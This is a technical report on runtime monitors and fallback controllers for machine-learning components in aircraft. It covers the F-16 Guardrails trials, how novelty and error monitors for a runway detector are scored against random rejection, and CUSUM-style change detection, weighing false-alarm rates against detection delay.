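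He and colleagues used a flight simulator to study how such limits depend on the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. A statistical model fitted to the simulated runs helps set the monitor's rules. These rules use no training images, but they depend on the simulated conditions resembling real ones. He and Schumann report no false-alarm or missed-alarm rates for the monitor.

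### Flight trials on a modified F-16

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a system called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the recovery command instead of switching abruptly between them:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_recovery, where λ = exp(−β · max(0, m)).

Here *m* is the safety margin along the simulated recovery and β sets how quickly the pilot loses authority as the margin shrinks. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the recovery function has full control. For altitude and position limits, the recovery manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

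A human pilot played the untrusted controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The team completed all 14 test points over five flights, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits. Acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a *g* because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model's. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The guardrails also took authority from the pilot earlier than necessary, while the aircraft was still relatively far from the floor.

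A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test of this architecture. But even if the 14 test points were a random sample of operations, 14 successes would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 19 per cent. Guardrails also had the aircraft's measurements of its state, so the trials did not test what happens when a learned model provides the only evidence of danger.

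### When only the camera can detect the danger

The monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of how close the aircraft is to danger. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says engineers need assurance that no machine-learning failure can make the monitor fail too. In the taxiing example, satellite navigation could provide an independent position, but an error of 1.3 metres would use up the entire margin at 25 knots and 5 degrees.

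The backup measurements have their own weaknesses. Inertial estimates drift, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds. Conventional image processing avoids the network's learned mistakes, but it cannot find a centreline hidden at an intersection. Torens and colleagues note that the TaxiNet team gave few details of how it checked the video used by its vision monitor.

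Monitoring a landing pad is harder because satellite navigation cannot show whether somebody is standing on it. If only the learned detector can find people, the monitor must rely on the detector's output to identify unsafe states. Engineers could add another sensor, such as a thermal camera, or estimate statistically when to trust the detector. Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitor and backup easier to verify than the learned component. For detecting people, a simple and reliable alternative may not exist.

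### Switching back, and states with no recovery

An aircraft that stays close to the threshold can cause rapid switching, as one hovering near the DLR monitor's height limit would. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. They can use two thresholds, for example handing over to the recovery function at a heading error of 10 degrees and handing back only below 8 degrees, or they can keep the recovery function in control for a minimum time. Blending removes the abrupt switch but can still leave an oscillation, as it did with the bouncing F-16.

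The network may not have recovered when the aircraft returns to the centreline, and it might immediately steer the aircraft off again. The TaxiNet design therefore included a fourth monitor, which checked whether the camera images resembled the training data before the aircraft resumed normal taxiing. So even this demonstration used the second view's method to decide when to trust the network again.

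Some states have no safe recovery at all, such as taxiing at 25 knots with a 10-degree heading error in the example. The standard deals with this by limiting where designers may use the system. If D_M is the set of conditions in which a verified monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_R is the set in which a verified recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the permitted conditions are

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_R.

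Designers have to fill any gaps with better monitors or recovery functions, or forbid operation there. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a poster from Schierman's team at Barron Associates, proposes using several recovery controllers to cover more of the aircraft's operating range. For a taxiing aircraft, a lower speed limit may be enough.

The calculation must also use accurate assumptions about the recovery. If ice reduced the braking from 2 to 0.5 metres per second squared, the sideways drift while braking at 25 knots and 5 degrees would grow from 3.6 to 14.4 metres. A monitor designed for a wet runway would switch far too late. The fourth view doesn't require a description of the training data, but it still requires declared operating conditions for the recovery function.

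### Triggering an early fallback with a statistical monitor

Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on an active runway. The controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore always keeps a safe fallback available. It repeatedly makes two plans with the same first step. One continues the mission, and the other uses only trusted sensors to reach a state where the aircraft can remain safe. If an alarm comes after the first step, the aircraft can follow the rest of the fallback plan. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it could not safely land. It slowed down and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side.

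A statistical monitor decides when to use the fallback. In taxiing simulations, a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings was exposed to night, rain and snow. The only trusted sensor measured speed, so no independent monitor could tell whether the aircraft was leaving the centreline. The statistical monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. A fault was an error of more than 1.3 metres in the network's position estimate or more than 7 degrees in its heading estimate.

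To set the threshold, they recorded the monitor's score at the first fault in each calibration run that had one. With *m* such runs, the chance of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1),

where δ is a risk level that the engineers choose. The bound holds if faults in operation follow the same distribution as those in calibration. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers tested the system on 900 more. The missed-fault rate stayed within the bound, and there were almost no false alarms even with the bound set at 5 per cent. With the bound at 10 per cent, no aircraft went more than 6 metres from the centreline. Over 80 per cent of the aircraft that stopped would have done so without the fallback, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

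The method needs examples of failure, which are scarce for a good model. A bound of one in a thousand would take about 1,000 calibration runs with faults. The controller also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

An early alarm lets the aircraft respond more gently. If the heading error is still only 1 degree at 25 knots, the aircraft can brake half as hard as in the earlier example and drift 1.7 metres, including the drift during the one-second delay. Where satellite navigation is reliable, a statistical monitor could trigger this gentle braking, while a separate path monitor could still trigger the hard stop if needed. If the statistical monitor missed a fault, the aircraft would then lose only the chance to brake gently. By contrast, nothing else could detect the danger in the simulations by Sinha and colleagues, so a missed fault could put the aircraft off the runway.

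## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong answer?

An early fallback helps only if the alarm that triggers it tends to sound when the model is wrong. Supporters of the second view expect unfamiliar inputs to produce wrong answers, while supporters of the third doubt that they reliably do. Researchers can test this on labelled data, but the result depends on how they score the monitor.

### Scoring a monitor

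Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare a system that uses the model alone with one that adds the monitor and one that has a perfect model. Each system earns a safety return *S*, which falls when someone comes to harm, and a mission return *M*, which falls when the system stops doing its job. Averaged over all inputs,

safety gain = S(model + monitor) − S(model alone)

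residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model + monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model + monitor).

If every image counts separately and all errors are equally bad, these three measures become the shares of images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and that the model gets right but the monitor rejects.

Even a monitor that rejects images at random achieves a safety gain. If the model is wrong on a share *e* of images and the monitor rejects a share *r*, the expected gain is *r* · *e*, which a useful monitor has to exceed.

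Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a small image classifier, using photographs with altered lighting. One monitor used features from an autoencoder and caught 57 per cent of the classifier's errors while rejecting 45 per cent of its correct answers. The other used the classifier's own features and did no better than random rejection, catching 23 per cent of the errors and rejecting 23 per cent of the correct answers. Using the classifier's own features therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will be good at finding errors.

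### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors would remain if a monitor could recognise every unfamiliar image. They used three standard image sets as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 test cases. The researchers simulated the perfect detector using labels that showed which images were unfamiliar.

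Even with images from new classes, which the network always gets wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most cases. The errors it missed were on familiar images. Under the other two kinds of change, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 8 per cent of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half of 20,000 images are new, the network makes 10,800 errors and the detector catches 93 per cent of them. If only 1 per cent are new, the network makes 1,784 errors and the detector catches 11 per cent. An aircraft that mostly flies in validated conditions is closer to the second case.

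The same reasoning shows when novelty is worth detecting. Let *q* be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let e_new and e_old be the error rates on unfamiliar and familiar inputs. A perfect novelty detector beats random rejection by

q · (1 − q) · (e_new − e_old).

If the model generalises well, the two error rates are similar and the advantage almost disappears, however accurately the monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs.

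Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 cases. The results changed when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of unfamiliar images. For example, a box-abstraction monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its novelty score could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

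*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split in a larger benchmark. It measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted photographs, the rate was 1.0 per cent with softmax confidence and 1.6 per cent with the Mahalanobis distance. For a network trained on house numbers and tested with photographs of animals and vehicles mixed in, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 4.9 against 5.3 per cent. Novelty methods generally did better only when the new images were of a completely different kind.

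Some of the disagreement may arise because common novelty scores measure novelty poorly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of only 0.537. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the same distance detected red ink on photographs of reddish skin lesions much better than black ink. A novelty monitor can therefore miss an obvious oddity if the oddity looks unlike what the model was trained to examine.

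### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared monitors of declared conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model errors on the same runway detector. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small version of YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that overlapped it by less than 70 per cent. The DLR flight test used a threshold of 50 per cent. With the 70 per cent threshold, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

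The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was in a declared approach cone, which ran from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and allowed up to 4 degrees of lateral deviation and 10 degrees of roll. It did not check the weather because the dataset has no weather records. The OOD monitor used the DLR team's four image properties, and the OMS monitor used box abstraction.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
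|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The last column is this report's own calculation, not a result from Dario and colleagues. Each entry is the share of images that the monitor rejected (its safety gain plus its availability cost) multiplied by the detector's error rate. The ODD monitor, for example, rejected 20.5 per cent of the images, so its entry is 0.205 × 0.202 = 0.041.

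By this comparison, the ODD and OOD monitors barely did better than chance, while the OMS monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The ODD monitor caught about 102 errors, and random rejection would have caught 92. Even if all the images were independent, that count could easily vary by about eight either way, so ten extra errors are weak evidence that the monitor works. The OMS monitor caught about 41 more errors than random rejection would have, which is much harder to explain by luck. But there were about 28 images of each runway, and if errors cluster on a few difficult runways, the uncertainty is larger for all three monitors.

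Dario and colleagues found that combining monitors yields nearly the sum of their individual safety gains, and concluded that the monitors complement one another. But random monitors would produce much the same pattern. Two independent random monitors with the same rejection rates as the ODD and OOD monitors would have a combined gain of 0.072, compared with 0.074 for the real pair. There is better evidence that the OMS monitor adds something, because it beats chance by itself.

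The three monitors together rejected 41 per cent of the images, including about half of the errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor. This is a small improvement for such a large loss of service, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

The ODD monitor is meant to keep the aircraft in the conditions that the developers validated, and it did check those limits, so a poor result on this test does not make it useless. The result shows only that this detector worked almost as well outside the cone as inside it.

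### Corrupted images reverse the order

The OOD monitor looks much better on the corrupted versions of the test images:

| Corruption | Error rate | OOD gain | OOD cost | OMS gain | OMS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Strong defocus blur | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Strong brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
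| Strong frosted-glass blur | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

Under strong noise, defocus blur and brightness, the monitor rejected every image and so caught every error. This is sensible when the detector is wrong on 82 per cent of the images, but less so in fog, where the monitor rejected more than two correct answers for every error it caught.

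All the images in a row have the same corruption, so the table cannot show how well a monitor separates corrupted images from clean ones. Combining the results for clean and corrupted images gives a better idea. On an even mix of clean images and images with strong noise, the OOD monitor would gain 0.43, compared with 0.30 for random rejection at the same rate. The OMS monitor would gain only 0.04, less than the 0.06 from random rejection at its own rate. With strong fog instead of noise, the OOD monitor would gain 0.16, compared with 0.14 for random rejection, and the OMS monitor would gain 0.06, compared with 0.03.

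Novelty was a good sign of error when the camera image was noisy, but a poor one when it was foggy. According to the formula for a perfect novelty detector, this is because strong noise raised the error rate by 61 percentage points, while strong fog raised it by only 9.

A supporter of the second view could reply that a correct answer on an unfamiliar image may be luck, so it is safer to reject such images before errors become common. The brightness results support this. The error rate rose from 28 to 45 to 60 per cent as the images got brighter, and the monitor already rejected 81 per cent of images at the lowest brightness level. An aircraft flying into worsening glare would have had an early warning. In fog, though, the error rate rose only from 24 to 29 per cent over the three levels, so rejecting images as readily would have made the model much less available and prevented few errors.

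### A larger detector and real photographs

The monitors in the runway experiment were deliberately simple, the network was small and the images were synthetic. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) studied a larger detector, YOLOv8l, on ordinary photographs of people. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. The researchers then set each monitor to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and measured the share of people the detector found in the images the monitor accepted. They point out that rejecting images at random should leave this share unchanged.

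Three novelty scores raised it to only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent. A monitor that compared the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, raised it to 84.5 per cent. This monitor had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the detector's misses, while the novelty scores used no examples of failures. But a simpler network trained on the same failures, using only DINO's features, reached 69.1 per cent, so the failure examples alone do not explain the result.

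Novelty scores became competitive with the monitor trained on misses when the style of the images changed greatly. Without a monitor, the detector found 24.9 per cent of the people in line drawings. The best novelty score raised this to 34.1 per cent, and the trained monitor raised it to 29.5 per cent. On photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, which are closer to what an aircraft would meet, the trained monitor did best, reaching 71.4 per cent compared with at most 68.3 per cent for the novelty scores.

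There is less evidence for more advanced monitors on runways. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, report an AUC of 0.96 for a monitor called "out-of-model-scope". It checks whether the network's internal features include the ones it normally uses to locate a runway. They tested it on a mix of runway images and crops that left out all four runway corners. This shows that the monitor can detect when a runway is missing, but it doesn't show whether the monitor can detect when the network has located a runway badly.

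### From single images to whole flights

All these experiments score each image separately, which can make a monitor look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and an emergency brake, in 53 runs with different image faults. When they scored each image separately, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by 0.065. When they counted accidents instead, it prevented only half of them, and availability fell by 0.80 because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

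False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site from an aerial image. The monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate site, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose. The monitor sometimes rejected the only good site, so the drone had to come down by parachute wherever it was. A runway monitor that forces an unnecessary go-around when fuel is low could do similar harm.

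### An experiment that could settle the question

Novelty is a useful proxy for error when unfamiliar inputs are much more likely than familiar ones to produce wrong answers, and when the novelty score responds to whatever makes them unfamiliar. In the runway experiment, strong noise met both conditions. Fog did not meet the first, because the detector still worked adequately in it. Medium frosted-glass blur did not meet the second, because it did not show up in the four image properties.

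To find out which case is typical in aviation, researchers would need recordings of complete approaches, with real weather and real camera faults appearing about as often as aircraft encounter them. The images that Bougacha and colleagues assembled would help with a first version, but they show only good weather, and researchers would later need real footage.

The researchers should test several detectors and set every monitor's threshold on runways that appear in neither the training nor the test data. They should then compare the monitors at the same rejection rate, with random rejection as the baseline, and count both the errors caught and the approaches interrupted. Confirming an advantage as small as the ODD monitor's would take about 10,000 independent images, and many more if the images come in groups from the same approach. If novelty scores clearly beat random rejection in this comparison,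 and a monitor trained to find errors adds little, the second view would be right in practice. If novelty scores stay near chance except when the camera is badly degraded, a simple check for image faults could replace them, and researchers would do better to work on detecting errors.

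## How much detection delay must be paid for few false alarms?

Whichever score performs best in such a comparison, the monitor still needs a rule for when a run of high scores justifies an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image is far too high. Suppose an airline will accept one false alarm per 10,000 flight hours, which at ten images a second is one in 3.6 × 10⁸ images. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still have 30 false alarms a year. The monitor can reach this rate by requiring more evidence before each alarm, but this delays detection.

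### What a false alarm costs in a cockpit

Aviation engineers distinguish a false alert, caused by a fault in the alerting system, from a nuisance alert, which a working system raises when the crew does not need it. Most false alarms from a statistical monitor are nuisance alerts, because the monitor is working and its score has crossed the threshold by chance. The US regulator (FAA, 2022) requires designers to minimise the effects of both and to prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary".

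Limits on false alarms can be strict, as they are for terrain-warning equipment, which alerts a crew that is about to fly into the ground. For the two more demanding classes of this equipment, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017) treats false warnings from a computer malfunction as a major failure condition. EASA's *CS-ETSO Amendment 2 Change Information* associates such warnings with a rate below one per 100,000 flight hours.

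EASA uses test flights instead of a maximum rate to limit nuisance alerts from terrain-warning equipment. When a small aircraft descends at 1,000 feet a minute on final approach, the equipment must give its warning by 121 feet above the terrain, which allows the pilot one second to react. It must not give a caution above 350 feet. These limits leave a window of about 14 seconds for the alert. No comparable window exists for monitors of learned components.

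Too many false alarms can make people respond slowly to real ones or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) observes that designers typically set thresholds low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and often don't realise that the resulting false alarms create this effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports that some aircraft collisions have been blamed partly on the cry-wolf effect.

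*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of air traffic control conflict alerts in en-route centres and 44 per cent in terminal facilities were nuisance alerts. These figures concern controllers at radar screens, so they are only indirect evidence about pilots. People ignore fewer alarms when they can check whether the alarms are valid. A pilot can check an alarm about height against an altimeter, but has no instrument for checking whether an image is unfamiliar to the model.

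The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on how often real shifts happen. If a real shift occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and a false alarm once in 10,000, ten of every eleven alarms are real. If a false alarm occurs every 100 hours instead, only one alarm in eleven is real, and a crew would have good reason to doubt the next one.

### Judging one image at a time

Suppose engineers scale the score so that it is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in validated conditions, and that a shift raises the mean to 1. The score then has an AUC of 0.76, about the same as that of the best single-image score Almansour and Tonguz tested on overhead images.

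The simplest rule, called a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when any single score exceeds a threshold. Walter Shewhart developed such charts for factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. To keep false alarms to one in 3.6 × 10⁸ images, the threshold must be 5.83. After the shift, a score must be 4.83 standard deviations above its new mean to cross that threshold, which happens about once in 1.46 million images. The average delay is therefore 41 hours.

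Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that the Shewhart chart loses information by ignoring past observations. A hundred consecutive scores of about 1 would be overwhelming evidence of a shift, but none would come near 5.83. The chart does have an advantage with large, sudden faults, because for a given false-alarm rate it maximises the chance of detecting a change on the first changed observation.

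### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let f₀ be the probability density of the score in validated conditions and f₁ its density after the shift. Each score *x* contributes a log-likelihood ratio,

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

which is positive if the score is more likely after the shift than before it. The monitor computes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ(x_t)), starting from S₀ = 0,

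and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold *h*. In the example, ℓ(x) = x − 0.5, so a score of 1.5 adds 1 to the sum and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5.

Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long normal flight from delaying a later alarm. Without it, an hour of validated images would bring the sum down to about −18,000, and it would take another hour of shifted images to bring it back to zero. Taking the maximum also removes the need to choose a window length, which a batch test requires.

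The speed at which the sum rises after a shift is the average of ℓ(x) over shifted scores. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = ∫ f₁(x) · log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] dx.

D is the average evidence one image provides, so the sum takes about h/D images to climb from zero to the threshold h. D is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a normal score whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2.

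The threshold follows from a betting argument. Imagine that a new gambler joins at each image with a stake of 1, and that every image multiplies each gambler's money by f₁(x)/f₀(x). While nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

∫ f₀(x) · [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1,

so the gamblers neither win nor lose on average. After *n* images they have brought in *n* altogether, and on average they still hold *n*. The same is true if the game stops when the monitor raises an alarm: the average total at that moment equals the average number of images before the alarm. But an alarm means that the richest gambler alone has at least e^h, because S_t is the logarithm of that gambler's money. The mean time between false alarms is therefore at least e^h images.

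For one false alarm in 3.6 × 10⁸ images, *h* can be ln(3.6 × 10⁸), or 19.7. With D = 0.5, the delay is about 39 images, or 4 seconds. The table compares the two rules at the same false-alarm rate, with each CUSUM designed for the shift in its row:

| Shift in standard deviations | AUC of the score | Delay with a single-image threshold | Delay with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 96 days | 63 seconds |
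| 0.5 | 0.64 | 24 days | 16 seconds |
| 1 | 0.76 | 41 hours | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 0.92 | 26 minutes | 1 second |
| 4 | 0.998 | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The threshold *h* grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making them rarer adds little delay. Going from one per 10,000 flight hours to one per 100,000 raises *h* by 2.3, which delays detection by less than half a second for a shift of one standard deviation and by about 7 seconds for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

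Accumulating scores has a much smaller advantage over a single-image threshold when frequent false alarms are acceptable. With a false alarm every 100 images, a single-image threshold would take about 11 images to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and accumulating scores would take about 6. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) made a similar comparison on text from language models, with a mean of 100 tokens (word fragments) between false alarms. Replacing a simple score with a better one shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the scores then shortened it by another 4.5.

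### What the optimality results assume

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that no other rule can do much better when false alarms must be very rare. Lorden considered all rules with a mean time between false alarms of at least γ and measured each by its worst average delay, taken over every possible time of the change and every possible history before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

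ln γ / D,

and CUSUM achieves it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for any γ, and not just in the limit. The threshold then has to be set so that the mean time is exactly γ.

These results apply when the scores are independent, the distributions before and after the change are known, and the change is sudden and permanent. A brief shift can go undetected. If glare raises the mean score to 1 for two seconds, the sum rises by about 10, half the alarm threshold, and then falls back to zero just as quickly.

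The mean time between false alarms can also be a misleading target. A rule that raised an alarm at once on half of all flights and waited 20,000 hours on the rest would have a mean of 10,000 hours, but nobody would want it. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, studies a class of rules that cannot hide early alarms in this way. CUSUM with the threshold above satisfies the same bound:

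Pr(false alarm within the first *t* images) ≤ t / e^h.

The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 5,000 in the first two hours, and at most 1 in 450,000 in an 80-second approach that starts with the sum at zero.

### A shift of unknown size

Engineers seldom know how far a shift will move the score. If they design CUSUM for a shift of δ and the true shift is θ, the sum changes by an average of

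δθ − δ²/2

per image. This is negative when θ is less than half of δ, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and only a lucky run of high scores can trigger the alarm. A monitor designed for one standard deviation would take about 7.5 hours to detect a shift of a quarter. The opposite mistake is much cheaper, since a monitor designed for a quarter would detect a full standard deviation in 9 seconds instead of 4.

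The generalised likelihood ratio avoids the choice by trying every starting image *k* and every shift size θ above some minimum, and keeping the combination that best fits the scores:

G_t = max over k and θ of Σ ℓ_θ(x_i), for i = k to t.

Searching over more possibilities makes a high value more likely by chance, so the threshold has to rise. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, gives a bound for this but describes it as usually too pessimistic. With a smallest shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the threshold rises from 19.7 to 26.4. Detection then takes about 5 seconds for a shift of a full standard deviation and 85 seconds for a quarter, about a third longer than if the size were known.

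Xie and colleagues call the computation a major drawback, because there is generally no simple update from one image to the next. This matters less here because the monitor has one number per image, so a window of the last few minutes contains only a few thousand numbers.

An exponentially weighted moving average is simpler:

Z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)Z_(t−1),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller value gives a longer memory. With λ = 0.05, the average varies only 16 per cent as much as a single score, so a threshold of about 0.93 is strict enough for the example. A shift of one standard deviation brings the average up to that level in a little over 5 seconds. But a shift of a quarter makes it settle near 0.25, well below the threshold, so λ has to suit the size of the shift as well.

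### Successive images are not independent

The 4-second delay assumes that every image brings fresh evidence, but successive camera images are correlated. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, study a simple model of this, in which each score is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus independent noise. A change then moves the mean gradually to its new level. The monitor can remove the predictable part and work with the residual,

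r_t = x_t − ρ · x_(t−1).

The residuals are independent, so the theory above applies to them. But subtracting most of the previous score also removes most of the shift. With ρ = 0.9, a shift of 1 in the score becomes a shift of 0.1 in the residual, whose standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. That is a shift of 0.23 standard deviations, which gives D = 0.026 and a delay of about 750 images, or 75 seconds.

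A correlation of ρ between successive images multiplies the delay by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which here makes it 19 times longer than before. A faster camera does not help much. If the monitor used only one image a second, the correlation would fall to 0.35 and the delay would be 72 seconds, so nine tenths of the images do almost nothing to shorten the delay.

Correlation makes high scores come in long runs, which would look like a shift if engineers kept the original CUSUM. In the example, a rough calculation gives a false alarm about every half minute instead of every 10,000 hours. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite many earlier studies in which charts designed for independent data led to seriously misleading conclusions on correlated data.

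Estimating the correlation is difficult too. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors on streams in which a classifier's errors were correlated over time. A correction estimated from a 600-step warm-up window missed the dependence between distant steps, and the false-alarm rate stayed between 56 and 74 per cent, compared with a target of 5 per cent for the study's calibrated detectors. At ten images a second, 600 steps is one minute of flight, which is far too short to learn how scores vary between a clear morning and a hazy afternoon.

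### Different phases of flight

Scores may also change for harmless reasons during a flight. Suppose the mean score is 0 in cruise and 0.6 on final approach, because a runway has more detail than open country. On every flight, a CUSUM calibrated in cruise would gain an average of 0.1 per image on approach and raise a false alarm after about 20 seconds.

Terrain-warning systems handle the same problem by changing their alert limits. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.010 Required Functions and Interfaces* advises designers to minimise nuisance alerts by reducing the required clearance during about the last nautical mile before the runway. The trade-off is still under discussion. RTCA (2024), a US standards body, asked its committee whether the premature-descent alert could react sooner to a wrongly set altimeter without causing more nuisance alerts.

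A statistical monitor can likewise have a separate mean, spread and threshold for each phase. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) did this for self-driving cars and had shorter detection delays than one global CUSUM, at the same or lower false-alarm rates. Airports may also need separate settings. *CUSP* (2026), a CUSUM-based system for off-road vehicles, uses one learned model everywhere but sets the alarm threshold to meet a false-alarm limit at each site.

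However, each extra phase or airport needs its own calibration data, and the aircraft has to identify the current phase correctly. Each airport's normal mean also has to stay fixed, because if it is updated with new data, a slowly clouding lens will come to look normal.

Another option is to silence the alarm when false alarms would be most disruptive. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) lists inhibiting alerts in phases such as take-off as a feature to evaluate. Inhibiting alerts by flight phase would make little sense for a runway detector, which the aircraft uses only on approach.

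### Many monitors at once

An aircraft may have monitors for several learned models, or several scores for one model, and each can raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data with 14 features and no change. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day and on 1.6 days with 200. Its usual threshold ignores how much small samples vary by chance.

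Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction led to fewer false alarms but more missed changes. However, the paper's detailed tables list the same number of false-alarm days with and without the correction, so the experiment is poor evidence for either effect.

For CUSUM, the delay added by extra monitors is easier to calculate. Ramdas notes that averaging several valid detectors of the kind he studies preserves the false-alarm guarantee, even if their scores depend on one another. *K* monitors can therefore share one false-alarm limit if each threshold rises by ln K. For 100 monitors, the increase is 4.6, which adds about 1 second to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, or 17 seconds if successive images have a correlation of 0.9. Combining CUSUMs is another way to handle shifts of unknown size. Four CUSUMs, designed for shifts of a quarter, a half, one and two standard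 deviations, would need thresholds only 1.4 higher than a single CUSUM would.

The crew still has to tell the alarms apart. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control in West Africa, warns that controllers may start to ignore all alerts when frequent false conflict alarms sound the same as the others.

### The time available on approach

If a shift is already present when the 80-second approach in LARD 2.0 begins, the monitor's delay uses up part of that time. The distances again assume a speed of 70 metres a second:

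| Shift in standard deviations | Correlation between images | Delay | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 seconds | 0.3 km |
| 0.25 | 0 | 63 seconds | 4.4 km |
| 4 | 0.9 | 5 seconds | 0.3 km |
| 2 | 0.9 | 19 seconds | 1.3 km |
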